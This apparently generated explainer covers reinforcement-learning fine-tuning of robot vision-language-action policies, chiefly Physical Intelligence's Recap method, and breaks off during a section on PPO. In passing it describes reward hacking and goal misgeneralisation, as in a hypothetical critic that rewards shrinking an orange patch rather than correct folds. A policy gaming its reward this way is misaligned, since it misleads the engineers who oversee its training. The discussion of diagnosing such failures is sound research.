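# Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of robot foundation policies, and what the learned value function shows about their goals

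## What is a robot foundation policy, and what does reinforcement learning add?

A policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. A robot foundation policy is one large neural network that serves as the policy for many tasks, and often for several kinds of robot. Most current ones are vision-language-action models, or VLA policies, which take camera images, the robot's own state and an instruction in ordinary language, and output robot actions. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the internet, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) requires a VLA model to generate the robot's commands itself, which excludes a language model that only selects from a set of ready-made skills.

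These policies first learn by imitation. People steer the robot by remote control, and the network learns to reproduce what they did. Some policies then go through reinforcement learning, in which the policy attempts the task, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training shifts the policy toward behaviour that scores well. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 183 contributions and describes this kind of practice as the emerging way past the limits of demonstrations. The score provides an explicit standard for what the robot should achieve, which imitation lacks. Often a second network predicts the score. Whether the score or the second network represents the robot's goal depends on how the parts fit together.

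### From images to motion

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent VLA policy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The policy has about 5 billion parameters, most of them in a vision-language backbone, with 860 million in a smaller "action expert" that produces the motion. Its inputs are up to four camera views with a short history, the positions of the robot's joints, and a text prompt. The prompt names the task ("peel vegetables") and can also name the current sub-step, the desired speed and the desired quality. The policy outputs an action chunk, a sequence of 50 future commands for the joints or the gripper. Most of the company's robots run at 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new chunk. A shirt fold that takes 200 seconds therefore uses at least 400 chunks, and no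 separate optimiser plans the whole trajectory.

Policies commonly produce a chunk in one of two ways. Early VLA policies such as RT-2 (2023) divided the range of each command into bins, gave each bin a token, and generated the tokens one after another, like words. This gives an exact probability for every action, but it rounds the commands and takes many steps. A later scheme, FAST, compresses the action sequence into fewer tokens (*Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models*, 2026).

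The alternative is flow matching, which turns random noise into a chunk by small steps. In training, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk $A$, draws noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, picks a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and blends the two into $A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau A$. The network receives the blend, $\tau$ and the observation $o$, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration:

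$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o) - (A - \epsilon) \|^2 .$$

At run time the process starts from pure noise at $\tau = 0$ and repeats the update $A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o)$ until $\tau = 1$. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, used ten such steps, and π0.7 uses five. (Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own update rule; *ScaleVLA* (2026) gives the version above.)

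The usual argument for flow matching is that it can handle differences between demonstrators. If half of them fold the left sleeve first and half the right, a network that predicts the average motion reaches for the middle of the shirt. Flow matching generates actions from random noise, so different noise samples can lead to different folds. However, it does not readily give the probability of a given action, which many reinforcement-learning methods need.

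### What imitation can and cannot do

The imitation objective is simple to write down. Given a dataset $D$ of observations $o$, prompts $C$ and recorded action chunks, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded actions most likely:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\,[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, C_t)] .$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is more of the same on demonstrations of one particular task. (With flow matching, the loss above stands in for the exact likelihood.)

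The first difficulty is that errors compound. A slightly misplaced gripper leaves the shirt in a position that no demonstration contains, where the next error is more likely and probably larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, the policy's total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is equivalent to failing at every step. If errors did not affect later steps, they would add up to about 1. The bound is a worst case, but in some problems the loss does grow with the square of the number of steps.

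In theory, this problem can be worse for robots because their actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in execution can exceed its error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even in systems that damp small disturbances by themselves. The proof covers any algorithm that learns only from expert data, including offline reinforcement learning, so adding a reward to the same demonstrations does not solve the problem. More complex policies can avoid it, and in the paper's simulations action chunking and diffusion (a close relative of flow matching) both helped.

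Chunking reduces compounding error, but the reason is not fully settled. Sa and colleagues give a common explanation, that a chunked policy has fewer decision points at which to go wrong. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this on 90 simulated tasks in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* A policy that chose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old, did as well as a chunked policy or better, so having fewer decision points apparently doesn't explain the benefit.

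Compounding error can also be reduced without a reward. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. If the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to $T$. However, *π\*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's announcement of its reinforcement-learning work, argues that in practice human corrections work well for fixing large mistakes, but people cannot time and execute them well enough to perfect speed and consistency.

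The other limit is that a policy that reproduces its data well is about as fast and as skilled as that data. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) write in *π*0.6* that imitation is at best as good as the demonstrations. More precisely, the training data sets the limit, and it need not all come from human demonstrators. Ai and colleagues label their recordings by speed, quality and mistakes, then prompt π0.7 for fast, top-quality, error-free behaviour, which steers it toward the better part of a mixed dataset. That dataset also includes attempts by policies that reinforcement learning had already improved. By imitating these attempts, π0.7 roughly matched the specialists and beat them on throughput in laundry folding and box building. It did clearly worse when trained without data from autonomous attempts. Imitation can therefore pass on an improvement, but it did not produce much of the improvement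 here.

### Reward, value and advantage

Amin and colleagues trained a robot policy to fold a T-shirt and place it on a stack. They trained it with Recap, which uses a value function to improve a VLA policy from its own attempts. Their scoring of this task is a convenient example.

A rollout is one attempt from start to end. Each time step has a numerical reward $r_t$, which in this scheme is −1 for every step before the last. At the last step, it is 0 if the attempt succeeded or a large penalty if it failed. A person judges whether the attempt succeeded, which means that the shirt was folded and stacked in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds. The reward rule and the human label together make up the specified reward.

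The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the rollout at time $T$:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} .$$

For a successful fold this is simply minus the number of steps that were left. The value function is the return to expect, on average, when policy $\pi$ carries on from the situation in view:

$$V^{\pi}(o_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} \,\Big|\, o_t\Big] .$$

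The superscript marks the policy, because a situation's value depends on which policy will act in it. The same half-folded shirt might have a value of −2,000 under a quick policy and −6,000 under a slow one.

The Q-function, $Q^{\pi}(o_t, a_t)$, is the same expectation with the next action fixed: the return to expect if the robot now lifts the left sleeve, say, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the difference, $A^{\pi}(o_t,a_t) = Q^{\pi}(o_t,a_t) - V^{\pi}(o_t)$, or how much better this action is than what the policy does on average. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a real shirt, so engineers train a network to estimate the value from images and the instruction. That network is the critic, or learned value function. With a critic in hand there is no need for a separate Q-function, because $n$ steps of real experience can take its place:

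$$A^{\pi}(o_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+n-1} r_{t'} + V^{\pi}(o_{t+n})\Big] - V^{\pi}(o_t) .$$

Suppose the critic's estimate is −4,000 when the shirt lies flat, which means 80 seconds of remaining work at 50 steps a second. The robot then spends 50 steps folding a sleeve. If the fold goes well and the new estimate is −3,850, the advantage is −50 − 3,850 + 4,000 = +100, so the robot is two seconds ahead of the earlier estimate. If the sleeve bunches up and the estimate falls to −4,300, the advantage is −350.

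This arithmetic addresses the problem of credit assignment, which is finding the action that caused a much later outcome. In Physical Intelligence's example, a robot fails to insert an espresso machine's portafilter because it grasped the handle at a bad angle some time before. A success label at the end cannot locate the bad grasp, but a good critic can because its estimate drops when the grasp happens.

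A reward model predicts success, progress or reward from images and an instruction, replacing the human judge. Given an image of the finished stack, it might output a 97% probability of success. It is easy to confuse with a critic, but a critic goes out of date when the policy improves, whereas an accurate judgement of the stack stays accurate whichever policy folded the shirt. Not every method uses both a reward model and a critic. Among online methods, PPO usually trains a critic, while GRPO compares rollouts within a group instead.

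### Three things that go by the name of objective

Imitation does have an objective, but its loss measures how closely the policy matches the data and has no term for whether the shirt gets folded. Sa and colleagues define a task-completion indicator, equal to 1 when the final observation satisfies the instruction, and write that a VLA policy is trained to reach the corresponding goal state. However, the imitation loss in their review does not include this indicator. If a demonstrator fumbled a sleeve, the loss on that recording is lowest for a policy that fumbles it too. The difference between matching the data and completing the task can show in behaviour. Ai and colleagues note that when the recordings always show the robot doing the same thing in a given scene, a policy trained on them will often ignore the instruction and repeat the recorded behaviour. To test for this, they asked policies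 to put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish bin, and π0.7 did this much better than its predecessors.

Imitation alone could give a policy a learned goal, which here means an outcome that the trained policy brings about across varied situations. The people it copies had goals, and their recordings include recoveries from mistakes, so a network that copies them well might retry a missed grasp from positions nobody demonstrated. Reinforcement learning starts from whatever imitation produced and adds an explicit quantity to maximise, the expected return $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\sum_t r_t]$.

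From then on, "objective" can refer to the specified reward, the learned estimate of it in a critic or reward model, or the policy's learned goal. The specified reward consists of a rule and some human labels. The estimate is stored in the weights of the critic or reward model. The learned goal, if there is one, is stored in the weights of the separate policy network and can be observed only through what the robot does.

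One task from Amin and colleagues illustrates the gap. The robot folds a single orange T-shirt that always starts flat in the same position, and a fold is labeled a success only if the collar faces up. Suppose training succeeds almost every time. The critic might have become accurate by tracking the size of the orange patch, which shrinks as the shirt is folded. The policy might have learned a routine that ends in a neat rectangle, with the collar facing up only because of how the shirt started. Nothing in the training set-up would reveal either fact. If the robot were given a blue shirt, or the orange one face down, the critic and the policy could both go wrong, in unrelated ways.

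One possible failure is reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the specified reward or the reward model without doing what its designers wanted. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy in a new situation competently pursues an outcome that matched the intended one only in training.

### What a diagnosable objective would require

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models*, a survey of more than three hundred studies, regard interpretability and alignment with human values as largely unresolved for generalist policies that generate their output token by token. An engineer who suspects that a policy has the wrong goal would want something easier to inspect than several billion weights. The critic is an obvious candidate because it outputs a number for every moment of a rollout, and Physical Intelligence has published videos with that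 number plotted alongside. The critic, or a reward model, would have to meet three requirements to make a policy's objective diagnosable.

People must be able to interpret the value function, and a plot of its output isn't enough for that. A value of −4,000 may mean certain success in 80 seconds, or 40 seconds of work with a 10% chance of a failure that carries a penalty of 20,000. People also can't tell from the number whether it depends on the collar or on the orange patch.

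It must also predict what the policy does in new situations. Agreement between the critic and the policy on the training task is weak evidence, because both learned from much the same rollouts and could agree there for unrelated reasons. The blue shirt and the shirt that starts face down are the informative cases. If the critic's estimate is higher for a collar-down fold in those cases, the policy should tend to produce collar-down folds.

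Finally, correcting the critic must correct the behaviour. Suppose engineers retrain the critic until it gives collar-down folds low values, then train the policy again with the new advantages. The policy should stop making collar-down folds, even from starting positions that were not used in the retraining. A critic that predicts behaviour may still fail this test, just as a barometer predicts rain but moving its needle does not change the weather. Recap uses the critic only during training, to mark actions as good or bad. The policy runs on the robot without it, so correcting the critic changes nothing until someone retrains the policy. The connection is less direct for π0.7, which imitated rollouts from policies that a critic had helped to shape. The training that Ai and colleagues describe for π0.7 itself includes no critic to correct.

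## How does Recap use a value function to improve a robot policy?

Recap uses the critic's estimates to judge whether each recorded action left the robot better or worse off than expected, and labels the action "positive" or "negative" accordingly. The policy then learns to imitate all of the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is at work, the label is always set to "positive". This technique is called advantage conditioning, and Recap is short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Amin and colleagues applied it to π0.6, one of Physical Intelligence's VLA policies, and called the result π\*0.6.

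Recap's main attraction is that it still trains the policy by a form of imitation, which doesn't require the exact probability of an action. Flow matching can't easily provide that probability.

### The training loop

Recap begins with pre-training on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, from many tasks and several kinds of robot. This produces a general critic and a general policy. For each target task, the engineers then go through these steps:

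1. They fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the task, with the label fixed at "positive". This is ordinary SFT.
2. They run the policy on real robots, and people mark each rollout as a success or a failure. On some tasks an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong.
3. They add the new rollouts to the task's dataset and retrain the critic on all of it.
4. They use the new critic to label the data, retrain the policy, and go back to step 2 if they want another round.

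Each round keeps the data from earlier rounds but retrains from the pre-trained networks rather than the previous round's networks, because Amin and colleagues found that this avoids drift over several rounds. A round takes about 200 hours on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip on average, ranging from 20 to 520. One round is often enough for a large improvement.

### How the critic learns from success labels

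The reward is the rule from the shirt example, −1 per step with a large penalty for failure. Only the person's judgment of whether the rollout succeeded is specific to the task, so the same rule works for shirts, coffee and any other task that a person can judge.

The critic has the same design as the policy but a smaller vision-language backbone, with 670 million parameters. It receives the robot's observations and the instruction, but not the action. Its training target for each moment of a rollout is the sum of the rewards that followed. If a fold fails after three minutes, every frame of that rollout gets a low target, including the frames from when everything was going well. One rollout can't show where the mistake was, but after training on hundreds of them, the critic gives lower estimates to situations that often come before a failure than to situations that rarely do.

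Tasks differ greatly in length, so Recap divides the returns for each task by the task's maximum episode length, which puts the critic's outputs between −1 and 0. A value of −0.5 is therefore equivalent to 3,000 remaining steps if the maximum is 6,000, and 15,000 if the maximum is 30,000.

The critic doesn't output this number directly. It divides the range into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each, and training minimises

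$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D}\Big[\sum_{o_t \in \tau} H\big(R_t^{B}(\tau),\; p_\phi(V \mid o_t, \ell)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a rollout from the dataset $D$, $\ell$ is the instruction, $R_t^B$ is the bin that contains the observed return, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the critic gives that bin a high probability. If a half-folded shirt could go either way, the critic can put some probability on a quick finish and the rest near the bottom of the range. The value is then the average over the bins, $V(o_t,\ell) = \sum_b p_\phi(V=b \mid o_t,\ell)\,v(b)$, where $v(b)$ is the value that bin $b$ represents. With evenly spaced bins, neighbouring bins would be 30 steps apart in a 6,000-step task, but the average can change by much less than that.

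Recap's critic learns from observed returns, so it estimates the value of a situation under the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data. In pre-training, the behaviour policy is the human demonstrators. In later rounds it is a mixture of the demonstrators and the policies that collected the rollouts, so the estimate can lag behind what the newest policy can do. Temporal-difference learning instead trains each estimate toward the next reward plus the estimate that follows it, and researchers can adapt it to evaluate a policy other than the one that collected the data. Amin and colleagues accept that their critic may be worse than a Q-function trained this way, but they chose it because it was simple and reliable. They also mix some web images and text into the critic's training to prevent overfitting to the robot data.

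### From values to labels

During fine-tuning, Recap calculates the advantage of an action with the $n$-step formula given earlier, looking $n = 50$ steps (one second) ahead.

Suppose a task can last at most 6,000 steps and the critic's value for the current situation is −0.50, which means a predicted 3,000 steps to go. The robot then works for one second, which takes 50 steps. If the value rises to −0.48, the predicted time left is 2,880 steps, and the advantage is −50 − 2,880 + 3,000 = +70 steps, or +0.0117 on the normalised scale. If the value falls to −0.51, the predicted time left is 3,060 steps, and the advantage is −110 steps. If the robot hesitates for that second and the value stays at −0.50, the advantage is −50 steps, so Recap can penalise slowness even when nothing has gone wrong.

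This calculation uses the critic's estimates for two moments one second apart. If the critic is 500 steps too optimistic about every situation with a blue shirt, the error cancels out, but if its estimate shifts because of something that changes during that second, such as glare on the cloth, the error goes straight into the advantage. Pre-training instead subtracts the critic's estimate from the return that the rollout achieved. This needs only one estimate per example, so it takes little enough compute to run during training, but it is noisier because everything that happened later in the rollout counts for or against the action.

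Recap then reduces the advantage to a yes-or-no indicator, $I_t$, which is true if the advantage is above the task's threshold, $\epsilon_\ell$. The threshold doesn't have to be zero, and raising it makes the policy more selective about what it imitates.

Amin and colleagues do not make entirely clear how they set the threshold in pre-training. Their 2026 conference paper sets it at the 30th percentile of the values that the critic predicts for the task. Read literally, this rule compares an action's advantage with a value. Values are usually far below zero, so almost every action would count as positive. If "values" means advantages, 70% of the actions would be positive. An appendix to the November 2025 version gives a different rule, under which about 30% of the demonstration data is positive, but the conference version's main text keeps the percentile rule. The share of positive examples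 in pre-training could therefore be about 30%, 70% or nearly 100%.

The 2025 appendix is clearer about fine-tuning, where the threshold usually makes about 40% of the newly collected data positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, it was only about 10%, because the policy learned from demonstrations was reliable but slow. With such a strict threshold, an action can be labeled negative without being a mistake. If the threshold were +90 steps, the action worth +70 steps in the example would be negative, even though it saved more than a second.

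### How the label enters the policy

The label is the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The policy first predicts its next sub-task in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then produces the motion. The label comes between the two, so it affects how the robot moves but does not directly train the choice of sub-task.

The loss for the policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t, \ell)\big].$$

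The term without $I_t$ trains the policy to imitate everything in the dataset, the term with $I_t$ trains it to imitate given the label, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. In practice, Recap omits the label at random 30% of the time during training instead of tuning $\alpha$, so one network learns to act both with and without the label. For the continuous motion, the flow-matching loss again replaces the exact likelihood.

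Neither part of the loss contains the return or the size of the advantage. The critic affects the policy only through a one-bit label on each example, so an action that saved 100 steps can get the same label as one that saved 1,000. The policy never learns to predict the critic's output. The policy also runs without the critic, so Recap adds nothing to the 100 to 150 milliseconds that one forward pass takes on an H100.

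Recap trains on all the actions, rather than using the critic to discard the bad ones and imitating the rest. In their announcement, Amin and colleagues argue that this is better because models generalise best when they have a lot of data. A clumsy attempt at a fold still contains information about how cloth moves, and the label keeps the policy from learning to copy the clumsiness.

### Why conditioning on improvement gives a better policy

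It may seem surprising that a policy can become better than its data by imitating that data. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the behaviour policy. Suppose that a new policy $\hat\pi$ takes the same actions, but with each action's probability multiplied by a weight $w$ that increases with the action's advantage:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\, w\big(A(o,a)\big).$$

Under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the average advantage in any situation is zero, by definition. Under the new policy it is

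$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w A]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(w, A)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]} \ge 0,$$

because a quantity that increases with $A$ cannot have a negative covariance with it. So the new policy's next action is on average at least as good as the old policy's, in every situation. A standard identity extends this to whole rollouts:

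$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(o_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is a sum of averages that are all zero or more, so the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the old one's.

Recap's weight is the probability that an action counts as an improvement, $p(I \mid o,a)$, raised to a power $\beta$. Estimating this probability for every possible motion would be difficult, but Bayes' rule provides a way around it:

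$$p(I \mid o, a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)\; p(I \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)} .$$

The factor $p(I \mid o)$ is the same for every action, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With the instruction $\ell$ included, the improved policy is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o,\ell) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I,o,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o,\ell)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

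If $\beta = 1$, this simplifies to $\hat\pi(a \mid o,\ell) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I,o,\ell)$, the distribution of positively labelled actions in the data. The network has already learned to imitate this distribution, so running it with "Advantage: positive" gives the improved policy without further optimisation.

In a made-up dataset, a robot picks up a sleeve by the cuff 80% of the time and by the shoulder seam 20% of the time. The label is positive for 30% of cuff grasps and 80% of seam grasps. Positive cuff grasps then make up 24% of the data and positive seam grasps 16%, so 40% of the data is positive. A policy that imitates only the positive data uses the seam in 16/40, or 40%, of cases. The better grasp is now twice as common, but the robot still uses the cuff 60% of the time.

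A value of $\beta$ above 1 pushes further in the same direction. With $\beta = 2$, the seam's share would be 64%. For flow matching, the robot can do this at run time by running the network with and without the label and exaggerating the difference:

$$v = v_\theta(o,\ell) + \beta\,\big(v_\theta(I,o,\ell) - v_\theta(o,\ell)\big),$$

where $v_\theta$ is the direction that the network predicts at each step from noise to motion. Image generators use the same technique, under the name classifier-free guidance, to follow a prompt more closely. Amin and colleagues warn that a high $\beta$ can drive the robot to the edge of the motions it has learned and make it aggressive. They therefore rely mainly on the threshold, with $\beta = 1$ by default and values from 1.5 to 2.5 in some cases.

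Another round of Recap also pushes the policy toward the better grasp, but a grasp now has to be better than before to get a positive label. Once the robot regularly grasps the seam, the new critic's predictions account for this, so an ordinary seam grasp is no longer better than predicted.

The formula gives zero probability to any action the behaviour policy never takes, however good that action might be. A neural network may generalise a little beyond its data, but Amin and colleagues describe their exploration as relatively naive. New solutions come from random variation in the policy or from human interventions.

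The proof also uses the true advantage, but Recap has only the critic's estimate of it. If the critic tracked the size of the orange patch, training would favour actions that shrink the patch.

Recap can also favor a worse action that occasionally gets lucky. The proof requires a weight that increases with an action's average advantage, but Recap labels individual outcomes. Suppose the threshold is +90 steps. A risky grasp gains 150 steps in 30% of attempts and loses 300 in the rest, for an average loss of 165. A safe grasp always gains 60. Only the risky grasp ever gets a positive label, so conditioning on "positive" would select the worse action. Stricter thresholds should make this more likely. The T-shirt task had the strictest threshold, but its success rate stayed above 90%, so the problem does not seem to have done much harm there.

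### Data that bypass the critic

Recap labels every demonstration in the SFT stage "positive", regardless of the critic's estimate. It does the same for the corrections that an expert makes by remote control in later rounds, so the critic labels only the autonomous parts of those rollouts.

Amin and colleagues write that they could have used the critic to label corrections too, but deliberately labeled them all positive so that the policy would treat the expert's actions as good, as DAgger does. They acknowledge that operators aren't always optimal and that taking over from a moving robot can be disruptive. A hesitant correction that wastes two seconds still gets a positive label, although the critic might well have given it a negative one.

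The critic may be an incomplete record of what the policy learned to do, because the policy can also copy expert corrections that the critic never rated. In the espresso task, 429 of the 843 rollouts collected on the robot included corrections. If the finished policy recovers well from a badly seated portafilter, its behaviour alone does not show whether it learned this from actions the critic rated highly or by copying an expert.

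### What the experiments found

Amin and colleagues tested Recap on a fixed robot with two arms, two-fingered grippers and three cameras. Human raters judged each rollout on several criteria, such as fold quality or damage to a box, and combined their judgments into one verdict of success or failure. Besides success rate, the main measure was throughput, the number of successes per hour, which rises with both speed and reliability.

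One laundry task began with a T-shirt or shorts in a basket. A harder version covered 11 types of clothing, and performance was measured on a button-up shirt, one of the most difficult. The espresso task required the robot to grind and tamp the coffee, lock the portafilter into a professional machine, extract a double shot and serve it without spilling. The box task took place in a factory, where the robot folded a flat sheet of cardboard into a box, labelled it and placed it in a crate.

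| Task | Time limit | Rollouts collected on the robot | Effect of training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds, no corrections | Throughput rose by about 50% |
| Diverse laundry | 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures fell by about half |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections, in one round | Throughput more than doubled, failures fell by about half |
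| Box assembly | 600 s | 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput fell in the first round and doubled in the second |

These comparisons start from the policy after SFT, which had already gone through Recap's pre-training. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except diverse laundry. Most of the remaining failures in the box task happened because the robot ran out of time.

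Much of the gain seems to come from speed. If failures in the espresso task fell by about half and the final success rate was a little over 90%, the earlier rate was roughly 80%. That increase can't double the number of successes per hour, so the robot must also have worked considerably faster, as a reward of −1 per step should make it do. In their announcement, Amin and colleagues claim that the espresso success rate more than doubled, which doesn't fit with failures falling by only half. The paper's more modest figure is probably safer.

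The robots also worked for long periods without interruption. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another spent more than two hours in a new home folding clothes it had not seen before. Amin and colleagues report that the robot in the home folded 50 items and that a run in the factory completed 59 boxes. These runs are good evidence of reliability, but they don't show how much of it came from Recap because there was no comparison policy.

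Two other experiments used T-shirts and shorts to compare Recap with other ways of training a policy from the same data and critic. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) also imitates the data, but it weights each example by an exponential function of its advantage. If the function's scale were 50 steps, the +70 action from the earlier example would count about 37 times as much as the −110 action, so most of the bad data would have almost no effect. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced much slower policies.

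The PPO variant was difficult to train because PPO compares an action's probability before and after each update, and that probability is hard to compute with flow matching. Amin and colleagues used an approximation instead and had to make very small updates to keep training stable. The resulting policy did not perform well.

Recap had a much higher throughput than AWR and PPO. Those two methods were helped by learning from data that better and better Recap policies had collected. But they were at a disadvantage because both started from π0.6, whereas Recap started from a version whose pre-training had already included the advantage label. PPO also normally learns from fresh rollouts by the current policy, and here it had a fixed dataset from older policies. The result is good evidence that advantage conditioning suits a fixed dataset, but weak evidence about PPO in general.

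The policy also performed worse when it learned only from demonstrations and corrections, without the autonomous rollouts. This supports the claim that practice improves the policy beyond what demonstrations and corrections achieve. However, none of the reported comparisons kept all of the data and removed only the critic, for example by labelling every action in a successful rollout "positive" and every action in a failed one "negative". It is therefore hard to know how much of the improvement came from the critic's moment-by-moment estimates and how much came from the extra data and the human labels of success or failure.

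### The collar experiment

The collar-up task with the orange T-shirt is the most direct test of whether Recap can change a particular behaviour. The shirt always started in a position from which the SFT policy often folded it incorrectly. Amin and colleagues ran two rounds of 600 rollouts each, and the resulting policy succeeded 97% of the time and worked quickly.

The reward had no separate term for collars. The collar requirement entered training only through a human's judgment at the end of each rollout, but training changed the robot's motions earlier in the rollout. If the critic produced this change, its estimates must have fallen around when a fold began to go wrong, or at least differed often enough between good and bad folds to make the labels useful.

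The strength of this evidence depends on whether people also showed the robot what to do. The 2026 paper states that the policy learned entirely from data the robot collected autonomously. For the same experiment, however, the appendix to the 2025 version lists about 1,000 autonomous rollouts and 658 with corrections. The corrections may have been collected and then left out of training, and the 2026 account should take precedence. If the policy did learn from them, some of the improvement came from copying experts, not from the critic.

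Even without corrections, the experiment shows only that changing the success criterion can change the robot's behaviour in the setting where it practised. Amin and colleagues also trained and evaluated their other policies in the same setting.

### What Physical Intelligence has published since

In the conference version of the paper, presented in July 2026, Amin and colleagues list several choices that worked well but may not be the best ones, including the number of bins, the threshold and the treatment of corrections, and they call for more systematic tests of them. They also note that Recap collects a batch of data and then retrains, whereas a fully online method would update the policy while the robot is working. Physical Intelligence had already moved in that direction in March 2026, when it announced a method that extracts an "RL token" from a VLA policy and uses it for fast online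 reinforcement learning on precise tasks, with a few hours of data.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a test version of a service that lets outside developers upload their own data, fine-tune the company's latest models and run them on hosted computers.

Ai and colleagues label the recordings for π0.7 by speed, quality and mistakes without using a critic. They round the length of each recording to the nearest 500 steps, and people score its quality from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes. An engineer can check these labels by watching the recording. Recap's label is harder to check because it depends on the difference between two outputs of a neural network and on a threshold that varies by task.

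## How does online reinforcement learning work, with and without a critic?

Online reinforcement learning uses much shorter cycles than Recap, which often stops after one or two large rounds of practice. The current policy attempts the task many times, a program scores the attempts, training adjusts the policy slightly, and the adjusted policy makes the next attempts. A run can take hundreds of cycles, so most of this work happens in simulators, where a program can reset the scene and check for success without a person.

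Practice is slow even in a simulator. In *RL-VLA³*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) timed a batch of 640 actions from π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence policy. The policy took 9 seconds to choose the actions, and the simulator took 22 seconds to compute what happened next. Their software runs simulation, action selection and training at the same time, which raised throughput by up to 85%.

### The policy gradient

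The methods in this section all build on the policy gradient, a formula for changing a policy's weights $\theta$ so that its expected return $J$ rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)\Big].$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to change the weights to make the action $a_t$ more likely, given the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$. The estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ sets the size and sign of the change, so actions that turned out better than expected become more likely and the others become less likely. If $\hat A_t$ were 1 for every action, the policy would just learn to imitate the rollouts. The formula doesn't require a derivative of the simulator or the reward, so the reward can be as simple as a yes-or-no score.

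It does need the probability of each action. This is easy to compute for OpenVLA, an open VLA policy with about 7 billion parameters, because it outputs actions as tokens. Each command has seven numbers, and the policy picks one of 256 tokens for each number. The log-probability of the command is the sum of the seven tokens' log-probabilities. If each chosen token had a probability of 0.8, the command's probability would be $0.8^7$, or about 21%.

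### PPO and what its critic does

A batch of rollouts shows how good the actions were for the policy that collected them. If one update changes the policy a lot, those estimates no longer apply, and the policy may get worse. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) deals with this by maximising

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)} .$$

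The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the action's probability under the new policy with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that collected the data. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. If a good action had a probability of 10% under the old policy, raising it to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further does not. For a bad action that also started at 10%, the objective stops improving once the probability falls to 8%. The objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so if an update has mistakenly lowered the good action's probability to 5%, the unclipped term applies and training can still raise it.

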